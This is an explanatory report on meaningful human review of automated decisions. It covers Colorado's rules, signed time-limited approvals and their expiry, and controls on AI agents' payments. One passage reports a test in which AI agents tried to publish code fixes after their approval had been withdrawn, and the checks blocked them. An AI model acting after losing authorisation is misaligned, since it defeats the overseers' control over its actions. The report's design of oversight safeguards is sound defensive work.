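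Staney points out that the presumption settles only whether the law covers the system, not whether anyone discriminated. Colorado's law covers more tools than California's privacy regulations do. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the Colorado law includes tools that merely guide or assist a decision, though not incidental, trivial or clerical uses. A careful manager who used a hiring score in both states could therefore take her employer outside the California regulations but still have to gather evidence in Colorado.

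Colorado's rules are not yet fully in force. Staney wrote on 3 December that the attorney general had adopted them but they were not final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law and, until 2030, must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

A federal court order also blocks enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act that SB 26-189 replaced, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The court issued it on 27 April with the agreement of xAI and the attorney general. The order covers replacement laws from the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

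This delays enforcement and also permanently prevents it for some violations. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, then under the order the attorney general could never act against an employer for a violation in January. xAI has 28 days from the rules' final adoption to file its request, so its deadline is 17 December if the adoption on 19 November counts as final.

### Human review after a rejection

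Colorado's law gives people a right to meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, but it does not require anyone to approve a decision in advance. The organisation must explain the outcome, including the technology's role, within 30 days. If the person asks for a review, the organisation has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, according to Staney. A request for more information about the system has a 15-day deadline.

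These periods add up. A claimant whose payments stopped on 1 March might receive the explanation on 31 March, ask for a review the same day and get the result in mid-May, about 75 days after losing the money. The ICO would not count this review as involvement in the original decision, because it happens after the decision takes effect.

A later review can still bring in facts that the first one missed. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the department later revised, did not require an organisation to accept additional information from a person until they requested human review. If software screened out a candidate for an incomplete work history, the organisation could have waited for the candidate to request a review before looking at the missing years.

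The draft also required the explanation to describe accurately what any human reviewers did. In one of its examples, an employer tells an employee who was turned down for promotion that two people reviewed the decision. Such a statement would commit the employer to an account that an investigator could check against its records.

The adopted rules say that AI "may not assist" in the later review. This is because if the first system misread the double wage payment and the reviewer asked another system to summarise the file, the summary might repeat the mistake. An organisation could also use AI to process reviews as quickly as the original decisions, and the person would then get a second automated decision signed by a human.

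However, the ban may also cover software that could help the claimant, for example by searching 200 scanned pages for a missing payslip or translating her letter. If it does, a reviewer will have less help correcting an error than the colleague who made it had. A narrower ban on AI that recommends an outcome or judges the evidence would remove most of the danger and keep some of these benefits.

The right is also limited, because the August draft provided for review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could argue that it can't review them all.

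### Is the presumption too broad?

The attorney general's office went through several versions of the presumption. In August it proposed two standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The office chose the second, which Byte Back had described as easier for organisations to satisfy.

The US Chamber of Commerce still objected. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. That draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the final decision was consistent with it. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would therefore trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this penalised accuracy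 and weakened the incentive to have a human review at all.

The point about accuracy is correct, since even a perfect reviewer at the benefits office would agree with the software in most cases. The adopted wording that Staney quotes answers the objection because the presumption no longer depends on agreement. It now applies to every decision-maker who sees the score, including those who reject it, and the Chamber is unlikely to welcome that wider scope.

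Crenshaw also argued that the presumption went beyond the statute, which requires that the output be more than a trivial factor and that it affect the outcome. The fact that a manager saw a score doesn't prove either condition. The attorney general's office can reply that it presumes these facts only until the employer offers evidence, but a court could still find that the rule goes beyond the statute.

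The Chamber proposed much the same factors as the test, including the decision-maker's authority, understanding and independent review. The two sides largely agree on what counts as a real review, but they disagree about who should lose when nobody can show what happened. If a state investigator found no record of the manager's reasoning, the investigator would have a weak case under the Chamber's version, while the employer would have the weak case under the presumption.

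The ICO's recruitment findings support the presumption. Most employers believed that people were making the decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. A rejected candidate cannot find this out, while the employer can record its manager's work fairly easily. The burden is heavier for small organisations. Colorado's law has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so a charity with six staff would need the same kind of evidence as a bank.

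Crenshaw's warning about incentives may be the more serious objection. An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the law's duties, which gives it a reason to review properly. But if employers cannot predict whether their evidence will be good enough, some may send every candidate the notice, accept the occasional request for later review and drop the careful review beforehand. Candidates would then know more about the software but receive less human attention before the decision.

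Crenshaw asked for another exemption, for tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an income limit. The ICO's draft treats simple rules similarly, on the ground that the person who set the rule made the decision. This works for a shop that has decided which payment cards to accept, but it is risky for public benefits. Robodebt also used simple arithmetic, and applied it to people whose income it did not fit.

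EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general at the same hearing to reconsider the draft. They raised possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply.

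### Can a regulator judge a review from records alone?

Records can often prove that a review was a rubber stamp, but rarely that it was meaningful. If a log shows that a reviewer approved 50 suspensions in one minute, or never opened the payslips, an investigator needs no further evidence. If it shows that she kept the file open for six minutes and opened both payslips, she may have read them carefully or may have been doing something else.

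Some of these conditions are also easier to verify from records than others. Timestamps show whether approval came before the decision took effect. Access settings show whether the reviewer could reject a proposal, though not whether her manager discouraged it. Training certificates are better evidence of attendance than of understanding. An investigator has to infer from the other evidence whether the reviewer actually considered the case.

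Summary figures can hide a token review. Suppose the recruiting manager has 30 green candidates, 50 amber and 120 red. She spends ten minutes on each green candidate and five seconds on each red one. She spends six minutes on each of 20 amber candidates and never opens the other 30. That makes 430 minutes for 200 people, or just over two minutes each on average. An investigator who saw only this average might think the manager hurried but looked at everyone. The time spent on each candidate would show that 150 people received almost no consideration.

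Written policies are even weaker evidence that a review is meaningful. In the ICO's case study, the manager's training told her to review every score, so the employer's documents would have described a good process. The ICO advises organisations to record how the human was involved in a decision, and Colorado requires them to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance. A record of only the approval and its time would do little to show how the human was involved or to demonstrate compliance.

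Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with Colorado in October 2026, calls for records of what reviewers actually considered. At the benefits office, the reviewer might write, "March income includes February's wages; payslips confirm; reject." It would be hard to write that without looking at the payslips, and the claimant or an investigator could check it.

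Approvals are harder to document convincingly. A note such as "Income exceeds the limit, no explanation on file" fits hundreds of cases, and a reviewer can paste it into all of them or let software draft it. An investigator could check a sample of these notes against the case files. If a file contains a payslip that explains the income, the note is false, which the investigator could not have learned from the note alone.

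Colorado's rule on decisions that go against the output raises a similar problem. A disagreement is good evidence that the reviewer had real authority at least once. But if employers learn that regulators look for disagreements, they can produce a few in low-stakes cases. Honest disagreements are also rare when a system is accurate, and the regulator may not know the system's error rate.

A regulator can learn more by interviewing reviewers, watching them work and asking them to explain particular decisions. But people work more carefully when someone is watching. The most direct test is to give reviewers some cases with known errors, without telling them which ones, and count how many errors they catch.

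## How does a time-limited approval work?

A careful review protects a claimant only if the office carries out the decision that the reviewer approved, while her reasons for approving it still hold. A time-limited approval helps to ensure this by tying the reviewer's signature to one decision for a set period. Before the system carries out a decision, it checks that the decision is the one she approved and that the period has not ended. Much of the recent technical work on such approvals concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as payments on someone's behalf, but the same safeguards suit a benefits office.

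### From proposal to expiry

When software at the benefits office proposes suspending a payment, the office shows a reviewer the evidence, and she signs or rejects the proposal. If she signs, her approval stays valid until the office uses it to suspend the payment, it expires, or someone withdraws it.

Each of these endings is final. If the approval expires on Tuesday, the office can't extend it on Wednesday, because nobody has looked at whatever arrived in between. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on AI agents, advises developers to prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval".

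Just before it suspends the payment, the system has to confirm that:

- the approval covers this exact decision
- an authorised reviewer signed it, and she did not propose the decision herself
- the approval has not expired
- nobody has withdrawn it or already used it
- the facts and the policy are the same as when she approved.

If a check fails or the system can't complete it, the system "fails closed" by blocking the decision, so here the claimant keeps getting paid. The system also never treats a reviewer's absence as permission. The lecture adds that a blocked action should return the reason, the current facts and a fresh proposal, so that the reviewer can see what changed.

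### Tying the approval to one decision

The lecture contrasts approving a goal, such as fixing some grades and notifying everyone, with approving one exact action, such as publishing a particular quiz to a particular student at a stated time. Approving a goal leaves the software to work out the details later, when nobody is checking them.

To lock in the details of a decision, the software calculates a digest, a short string of characters that identifies the decision record like a fingerprint. The same record always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a proposed format for signed human approvals, includes test data in which a payment of 100.00 to a test account has a digest that begins YlHp3M4J, and a different amount gives one that begins dsMPtqVB.

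The reviewer signs the digest with a secret key, which she might keep on her phone and unlock with her fingerprint. If anyone later changes the claimant or the date, the record's digest will no longer match the one she signed, and the system will refuse to act. Every system that calculates the digest must first write out the record the same way. Otherwise a valid approval could fail because one system lists the claimant first and another lists the date first.

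A reviewer cannot read a digest, so she relies on her screen to see what she is signing. If a software fault showed her one claimant's details with the digest of another's, she would validly sign a decision about the wrong person. Thallapelly therefore adds a second digest, of the text on the screen. The system carrying out the decision must recalculate both digests and refuse any approval that lacks the second.

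The digests would still match if the office used the same approval twice. For example, it could suspend a payment, restore it after the claimant telephoned, and then suspend it again under the old signature. To prevent this, each approval carries a one-time number, a long random number that the system records when it acts and never accepts again. Thallapelly requires the system to record the number only after every other check has passed. Otherwise, a damaged copy of an approval could use up the number, and the system would reject the genuine one.

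This protection works only if every system that accepts approvals checks the same list of used numbers. If two regional payment systems kept separate lists, each could accept the same approval once.

### Expiry, policy and facts

The approval also contains an expiry time. The lecture's sample code allows 15 minutes, and Thallapelly recommends no more than 120 seconds. Such short periods suit actions that follow immediately. A benefit suspension may be due days later, so how long its approval should last is a separate question. The reviewer's device sets the expiry time, and a faulty or compromised device could set one far too late, so Thallapelly also has the system that carries out the decision impose its own maximum.

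Including a reference to the policy version in an approval prevents its use after the rules change. Suppose the office decides on Tuesday that one month of high income no longer justifies a suspension. Monday's approvals have not expired and still match their decisions, but the system will refuse them if each contains a digest of Monday's policy. Correcting a spelling mistake in the policy would also invalidate them, so the office should keep the rules that decide cases in a separate document from the general guidance.

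Changes in the facts are harder to detect. Thallapelly warns that a matching digest is evidence of what a person approved, but not evidence that the information is still correct. In the earlier example of the worker who received two months' wages at once, the proposal lists double her usual income. If her payslips arrive after the reviewer signs, the proposal doesn't change and every digest still matches. The system has to recheck this kind of information before it acts.

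One way to do this is to store the version number of the claimant's file with the approval and compare it with the current version. A new payslip would then block the suspension, but so would a new telephone number, which would send the case back to a reviewer needlessly. The office could track only income records instead, but it might then miss a letter explaining the extra wages. The broader check protects claimants better but gives reviewers more work. Neither check would catch a payslip that has arrived but hasn't yet been added to the file.

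### Who may approve

The person or program that proposes a decision must not approve it. If a caseworker, rather than software, starts a suspension, the system should refuse her signature as approver. It should take the names of eligible approvers from the office's current list, never from the request. Someone standing in for an approver needs separate proof of that authority.

For some decisions, the policy may require a minimum number of approvers, such as two out of five. Both approvers must then sign the same decision before it expires. The UT Austin lecture suggests requiring two people, or an emergency procedure, for irreversible or destructive actions such as deleting data.

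A threshold of two approvals for all 400 daily proposals would cut the time for each review at the benefits office from 3.6 minutes to 1.8. The office would do better to reserve the second approval for cases where it couldn't easily correct a mistake, such as those where the claimant could lose her home. The second reviewer should also have information that the first lacked, for the reason the Uber case showed.

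### Making all the checks in one step

If the system finds the approval valid at ten o'clock and suspends the payment five seconds later, a supervisor could withdraw the approval in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the system must therefore make the checks and the change in one indivisible step. Databases can do this with a transaction, which either completes in full or leaves everything as it was.

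A single approval must also pass every check. Suppose one reviewer approves a suspension after reading version 7 of a claimant's file. A payslip is then added, creating version 8, and a second reviewer approves the suspension based on that version but later withdraws her approval. A system might check separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current file. It would find both, because the first approval is live and the second matches version 8, yet no live approval covers the suspension on the current facts. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the system would apply every check to each approval and reject both.

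Approvals and payments often sit in separate systems that cannot share a transaction. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a reservation for the exact action. The reservation expires and works only once, and the payment system uses it up as it carries out the action.

Santos-Grueiro tested this kind of check on AI agents that fixed software bugs and then tried to publish their fixes after losing permission. A system that checked only whether the software was unchanged let through all 12 changes that had lost approval, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication let through none. In a separate speed test, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. The results apply only where every action passes through the checking system and the policy names every relevant fact. A benefits office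 could easily buy the software but would still have to decide which facts its policy should name.

### Suspending a benefit payment

The benefits office could combine these safeguards in two short procedures, one for when a reviewer considers a case and one for when the suspension is due.

```
review(decision, reviewer):
    file = current_file(decision.claimant)
    show(reviewer, decision, file)
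    if reviewer rejects:
        record_rejection(decision, reviewer)
        stop
    return signed_approval(
        reviewer        = reviewer,
        decision_digest = digest(decision),
        policy_digest   = digest(current_policy),
        file_version    = file.version,
        one_time_number = new_random_number(),
        expires_at      = now + validity_period)

suspend(decision, approval):
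    in one transaction:
        require signature_valid(approval)
        require may_approve(approval.reviewer, decision)
        require approval.reviewer != decision.proposer
        require approval.decision_digest == digest(decision)
        require approval.policy_digest == digest(current_policy)
        require approval.file_version ==
                current_file(decision.claimant).version
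        require now < approval.expires_at
        require not withdrawn(approval)
        require not used(approval.one_time_number)
        mark_used(approval.one_time_number)
        stop_payment(decision)
    if any line fails or cannot run:
        undo the transaction and keep paying
        return the case to a reviewer, with the reason
```

The approval records the version of the file that the reviewer saw, so a payslip that arrives while she is reading will block the suspension. If the office wanted two approvers, it would run the same checks on both approvals and confirm that different people had signed them.

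### A $2.4 million transfer

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, combines most of these safeguards in one design and illustrates it with an imaginary bank transfer. An AI agent proposes releasing $2.4 million. The company has a policy for transfers above $100,000, now in its twelfth version, and this transfer needs two approvers. The events take place on one afternoon:

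| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:21:04 | The agent proposes the transfer |
| 17:21:05 | The system issues the approval request, and the 15-minute window opens |
| 17:24:40 | An approver, the company's controller, signs |
| 17:25:02 | The system records the approval as used |
| 17:36:05 | The window would have closed |

The second approver must also sign before the system can use the approval, although Schrock gives no time for that signature.

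Schrock's 15-minute window opens when the system issues the request, so it includes the time approvers spend reading. The controller took 3 minutes and 35 seconds to approve, and the system used the approval 22 seconds later. At the benefits office, a request timed this way could expire while still in a reviewer's queue. The office could instead start the clock when the reviewer signs, but then the validity period would no longer limit the proposal's age.

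In Schrock's design, an approval request ends when the system uses it, an approver refuses it, or it expires. Approvers sign refusals too, so someone who turned down a transfer can later prove it. The design has no separate "withdrawn" state, but the system must check for revocation where the policy calls for it. Thallapelly provides no way to withdraw an approval, arguing that a short life and single use achieve much the same result. That is reasonable for an approval that lasts two minutes, but a benefits office whose approvals lasted a week would need a way to withdraw them.

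A check can have three results: the evidence meets the requirements, it fails them, or the system can't determine which, for example because it can't reach the current list of approvers. Schrock forbids treating that last result as a pass. Even if the evidence meets the requirements, the bank doesn't have to pay, because the approval is only evidence and the system that grants permission still makes the decision.

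The design is one company's proposal, not a standard. Schrock, of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., published it as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The August 2026 version expires on 17 February 2027. Thallapelly's proposal is also an Internet-Draft, and the two drafts have influenced each other. For instance, Thallapelly's warning about outdated facts answers a question from Schrock.

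There is some evidence that the design works as software. The company has used mathematical models to check properties such as whether an approval can be used only once, and in July 2026 a separately written program passed 164 of the company's published tests. That result does not cover the current, larger set of tests, and the company's reference software still lacks parts of the design, including the checks on delegated authority.

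### What the receipt cannot prove

After the transfer, the system assembles a receipt containing the signatures and the record that it used the approval. An auditor can verify the receipt offline, without the company's database. This is much stronger evidence than a log entry that the company could edit.

But Schrock says a receipt does not prove the approver understood what she signed. Better cryptography makes an attestation harder to forge, but a rubber-stamp approval would produce the same receipt as a careful review.

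Schrock lists other things that a receipt does not prove on its own:

- that the transfer was legal or safe
- that the bank carried it out
- that the approver's screen showed the transfer she signed
- that the key belonged to the named person, which depends on how carefully the organisation registers its approvers
- that no separate system accepted the same approval
- that the approver's key is still valid today.

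Schrock also offers an optional check, similar to Thallapelly's second digest, on the text prepared for the screen. The check narrows the third gap but can't rule out a faulty or compromised display. Even when two approvers are required, they can collude, or someone can coerce one of them.

The protection also depends on where the check happens. In the strongest arrangement, the payment system refuses any transfer without a valid approval. In a weaker one, a separate program makes the check, and the staff who control it can bypass it. In the weakest, transfers go ahead with or without approval, and the system only produces receipts for auditors. A company could therefore hold a genuine receipt for every approved transfer even though nothing would have stopped an unapproved one. An auditor should ask which arrangement the company uses before relying on its receipts.

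Schrock would restrict sign-off to infrequent, high-risk actions and have organisations monitor how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse. The benefits office has 400 proposals a day, far more than Schrock intends sign-off to cover.

### How European banks link a code to a payment

Bank customers in Europe already use a simpler form of this safeguard when they confirm an online payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The customer's confirmation generates a code that is specific to both, and the bank may accept that code only once. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code. If a customer approves €80 to a shoe shop and the shop then raises the price to €85, she has to confirm again. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. It leaves the choice of technology open, and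 its introductory text mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures.

This link is narrower than Schrock's because it covers only the amount and the payee. The regulation's articles on the code also set no expiry time for an unused code, although they limit an inactive online banking session to five minutes. But a customer confirming a payment has a much better reason to pay attention than a reviewer at the benefits office, because she may lose her own money if she overlooks a wrong amount, whereas the reviewer's oversight stops someone else's.

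The regulation also lets a customer confirm many payments together, provided the code is specific to the total amount and the specified payees. One batch might contain thousands of account numbers, as someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority. Software can bind a code to 3,000 salaries as firmly as to one, but nobody will read 3,000 account numbers on a phone. The regulation does not require the code to cover how the total is divided, so an employer that wants to protect each salary should bind the code to a digest of the whole list. The benefits office could do the same for a batch of 50 suspensions.

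### Approving purchases by AI agents

Dynamic linking depends on the customer being there to confirm the payment, but the customer may be absent when an AI agent does the shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that it may pay. Both contain a digest of the merchant-signed checkout, so neither remains valid if the basket or price changes.

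If the user is present, she sees the final checkout and approves it on a screen that no language model controls. This is close to a single-use approval in Schrock's sense and gives her the same chance to notice a mistake.

If she is absent, she signs limits in advance. She might allow the agent to buy running shoes in her size for up to €120. When the agent finds a pair, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase falls within her limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish the task. To prevent several purchases on one approval, it also prohibits the agent from presenting another advance mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. The protocol relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it also treats agents as potential attackers, so a payment company would be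 wise to keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

In this second mode, the user gives a narrow standing approval but never approves the actual purchase. An ugly pair of shoes at €119 would pass every check.

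## How long should an approval stay valid?

An approval should last only as long as the facts behind it are likely to hold. For a payment by an AI agent, that may be the two or 15 minutes that software designers allow. A benefits office that approves a suspension on Monday for a payment due on Friday needs longer, and a manager who approves a whole class of suspensions in advance needs longer still.

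### Time, events and number of uses

A time limit ends an approval after a fixed period. It works even if nobody notices that the facts have changed, but the period is a guess. A one-week limit would let through a suspension whose grounds disappeared on the second day, and would send a case back on the eighth day even if nothing had changed.

An event limit ends an approval when a specified change occurs. The benefits office's checks on the claimant's file and the policy are event limits, and a new version of the software's model could trigger another. Event limits miss any change that nobody listed in advance or that the office doesn't hear about, such as a claimant spending her savings.

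A use limit ends the approval after a set number of uses, usually one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, favour deciding authorisation for each action over granting broad trust at the start. A higher limit can suit a standing approval. The manager might approve a new rule for its first 200 suspensions, then review the results. The office would reach 200 sooner in a busy month, so the review would come sooner when the rule was affecting more people. But a use limit doesn't account for age, so a single-use approval would still be valid after six months if no one had used it.

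Each limit misses something, so rule-makers often combine them. Under a US rule for psychiatric residential facilities, reproduced by FindLaw, an order to restrain a resident expires when the emergency ends or after a set time, whichever comes first: four hours for residents aged 18 to 21, two hours for those aged 9 to 17, and one hour for younger children. The hospital rule in the Federal Register (2006) adds a kind of use limit. Staff who release a patient early need a new order to restrain him again, even if the first has not expired.

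### Why the clock should start with the data

Suppose a reviewer approves a suspension on Thursday because the claimant's savings were too high on Monday. If the approval lasts four days from the signature, the office could still use it the following Monday, when the savings figure would be a week old. If it lasts four days from the date of the figure, it expires on Friday.

Counting from the signature also hides delays. When the queue grows, reviewers rely on older information when they sign, yet every approval gets the same four days. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) therefore count an approval's age from when the system observed the facts, so the age includes the time the approver took to decide. If a decision depends on several facts with different dates, the office can work out an end date for each and use the earliest.

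In *Sgro v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a search warrant that an official had reissued on old evidence. The official first issued the warrant on 6 July 1926, to search a New York hotel for alcohol, after a witness swore that he had bought beer there. According to the government, the purchase took place on 29 June. Agents did not search the hotel within the ten days that the law allowed, so the official changed the date on the warrant to 27 July, 28 days after the purchase, and reissued it.

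The court held that nobody could revive an expired warrant by changing its date. The official needed proof that there were grounds for a search at the time of the new warrant. Justice McReynolds would have gone further and barred any warrant based on a sworn statement more than ten days old, a limit that runs from a date much closer to the evidence. Two other justices thought the old statement was still good enough. The government had argued that a hotel selling beer in June probably still had some in July, and the agents did find beer and gin there. Evidence goes stale faster when the facts change faster, so no fixed number of days suits every case.

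### Expired approvals in five simulated systems

Shraga and colleagues measured how quickly approvals go stale in simulations of five computer systems that adjust themselves as they run. The systems were a wireless sensor network, a cloud-computing service, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image-recognition service that switches between models, and a service that assigns jobs to servers. In each, a controller keeps proposing actions, and a checking program accepts or rejects them using a threshold for one measured quantity, such as a 10% loss of data packets in the sensor network.

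The researchers had the same program judge each proposed action again later, using the conditions recorded at that point. After eight simulation steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job-assignment service and 48.4% in the sensor network. Some verdicts changed from rejection to approval, which is more a missed opportunity than a danger. Of the approvals that were right when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight steps later.

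A shorter validity period would have helped in the marketplace, where the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Cutting the period from eight steps to one would have made almost no difference in the sensor network and the cloud service, where the share was already near 48% after one step and hardly moved after that.

The researchers' alternative gives each approval its own validity period:

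```
validity period = distance from the threshold
                  / recent rate of change
```

An approval lasts longer when the quantity it is based on is far from the threshold, and expires sooner when that quantity is changing fast. The rate of change is a running average of the size of recent changes, up or down, with 10% weight on the latest change and 90% on the previous average. The rule also caps the approval period, so that an approval doesn't last almost indefinitely just because the quantity briefly stopped changing.

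The researchers compared the full rule with versions that used only one of its two parts. For each method, the table shows what percentage of the approvals it let through were right when given but wrong eight steps later.

| System | No time check | Distance only | Rate of change only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Cloud service | 24.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
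| Marketplace | 13.8 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Image recognition | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Job assignment | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The full rule cut the range from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Distance alone did even better on this measure, but a method can always reduce expired approvals by blocking more actions, including good ones. The researchers checked for this problem only in the sensor network, by comparing overall performance scores. The system scored −960 both with no time check and with the full rule, −1,050 with distance alone, and −1,200, the worst score, with a fixed deadline. They tested only one deadline in one system, and a different deadline might have done better. Still, a fixed deadline treats comfortable and borderline approvals alike, so it is likely to discard good approvals while keeping some bad ones.

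These results come from simulators, and the length of a step differs between them. In the main experiment, the checking program itself was the approver, so every approval was correct when given and could only become wrong later. Human reviewers also approve things that are wrong from the start, which a validity period cannot fix. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as approvers, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong eight steps later. Those errors include both approvals that went stale and approvals that were wrong from the start, and the researchers did not test their rule on these approvers.

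The rule uses recent movement to predict future movement, so a sudden change can still make an approval wrong well before it expires.

### A claimant with £600 too much in savings

Suppose the benefits office stops payments to people whose savings exceed a limit. A claimant's savings are £600 over it and have recently moved by about £150 a day. At that rate, they could fall to the limit four days after the date of the bank balance. If the balance was already three days old when the reviewer signed, the approval has one day left.

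With the same daily movement, an approval for a claimant £6,000 over the limit would last 40 days, unless the office set a lower maximum. For a claimant £100 over, it would last less than a day, and the office would do better to check her balance again just before suspending the payment. The office should also refresh the balance before a reviewer opens the file. In the £600 case, if the balance were more than four days old, the approval would have expired before anyone signed it.

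The rule is cautious in assuming that every movement brings the savings closer to the limit. If the savings were equally likely to rise or fall by £150 each day, the chance of reaching the limit within four days would be only 1 in 16, because they would have to fall on all four. But the claimant may spend little for three weeks and then pay £700 in rent, which would take her below the limit in one day. The running average would be slow to reflect this payment, rising only from £150 a day to £205. The office knows when rent is usually due, so it could end the approval before then.

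The rule also depends on having a number to measure. In the earlier case of the worker who received two months' wages at once, her recorded income was well over the limit and wasn't changing, so the rule would have kept the approval valid for a long time. But the explanation in her payslips showed that the suspension was wrong, and only an event limit that responds to new documents would stop an approval signed before the payslips arrived.

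### How often to renew a standing approval

The manager who approves every suspension based on the death register has no single balance to compare with a threshold, but she can estimate how often such an approval becomes invalid and how much harm it does until someone notices. An approval might become invalid, for instance, because the register starts sending faulty records. Renewing the approval too often wastes staff time, while waiting too long keeps a bad approval in force. Engineers face the same choice when they decide how often to inspect equipment for hidden faults.

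Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, λ the daily rate at which approvals become invalid, *h* the harm per day from an invalid approval, and *T* the number of days between renewals. Renewals then cost *c*/*T* a day. The chance that an approval becomes invalid between renewals is about λ*T*. When one does, it happens halfway through on average, so the invalid approval stays in force for *T*/2 days and does *hT*/2 of harm. Multiplying the chance by the harm and dividing by *T* gives an expected harm of λ*hT*/2 a day.

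```
daily cost = c/T + λhT/2

T* = √(2c / (λh))
```

A longer period reduces the first part of the daily cost and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best period, *T*\*.

If a renewal costs £50, approvals become invalid at a rate of 0.01 a day (about once in 100 days) and an invalid one does £1,000 of harm a day, *T*\* is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 days. The total cost is then about £32 a day, compared with £55 for daily renewal and £42 for weekly renewal. Renewing every two days or every five would cost £35 a day, so the office doesn't need precise estimates. Because of the square root, a harm estimate that was four times too low would only double the period.

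The formula assumes that:

- the rate at which approvals become invalid is constant, and low enough that one rarely fails within a single period
- harm builds up evenly until the next renewal
- nobody discovers the problem between renewals
- every renewal catches an invalid approval and stops the harm at once.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If each renewal had only a 60% chance of catching the problem, a bad approval would often survive several renewals. The best period would fall to about 2.1 days, and the daily cost would rise to about £48. Under the formula, poorer reviews therefore lead to more frequent reviews, which may make them worse. Even in the original example, only about one renewal in 32 would find anything wrong, and a manager who has confirmed the same approval 31 times may not look hard at it the next time. Event limits can reduce this burden by prompting a review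 when the office knows something has changed.

### Old evidence and new errors

A standing approval often depends on an error rate that staff measured earlier. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers when a payment company may let software approve transactions without a person. Staff audit a random sample, but they may not learn which payments were fraudulent until days later. Deng proves that these past results cannot guarantee the current error rate unless the company also assumes a limit on how fast the rate can change.

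Deng's method therefore takes the highest error rate that is plausible given the audits and adds an allowance for each day of the evidence's average age. The company may automate only if the total stays within its risk limit. In one simulated example based on real payment data, 6,643 audits had found 85 errors, and the evidence was about 15 days old on average. The highest plausible error rate was 1.906% and the limit was 2%, which left a margin of 0.094 percentage points. Spread over 15 days, that margin allows the error rate to rise by only about 0.006 points a day. This reverses the calculation in *Approved Too Late* by starting with the age and solving for the rate of change.

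Underestimating the allowance for change is dangerous. Deng tested a case where the true error rate was slightly above the limit. The method wrongly authorised automation in up to 99.96% of trials when it assumed no change, in up to 61% with half the correct allowance, and in about 4% with the correct one. Overestimating the allowance nearly eliminated these errors but also blocked almost all the safe automation.

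Deng also found that a company can audit too rarely or too often. In the same payment data, with a three-day wait for results, staff reviewed 27.0% of transactions in total when they audited 5% of the automated ones. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automation. The total then rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%, as the audits themselves took more staff time. This supports the general shape of the renewal trade-off but not the square-root formula, and the best audit rate differed in other data.

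### Legal time limits and the reasons for them

Lawmakers have set validity periods for several serious decisions without using any such calculation.

| Approval | Longest period | How to continue | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint of a violent hospital patient (US) | 4 hours for adults, 2 for ages 9–17, 1 for under-9s | New order; in-person assessment after 24 hours | Professional practice |
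| Search warrant (US federal) | 14 days | New warrant with current grounds | Close to the old limit, and a multiple of seven |
| Wiretap (US) | 30 days | New application and findings | None in the provision itself |
| Software tool used in aircraft certification | No fixed period | Requalification, or proof that a new setting is equivalent | Not applicable |

When the US agency responsible for Medicare asked for comments on its time limits for restraint orders, one person objected that they were arbitrary and had no basis in research. Others wanted to cut them to half an hour for children, one hour for adolescents and two for adults. The agency replied in the Federal Register that it knew of no research or data suggesting that one-hour orders were better, and that it considered its limits consistent with professional standards. Relias Media's *HCFA mandates new limits for restraint, seclusion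 use* reports that the 1999 hospital accreditation standards contained the same figures.

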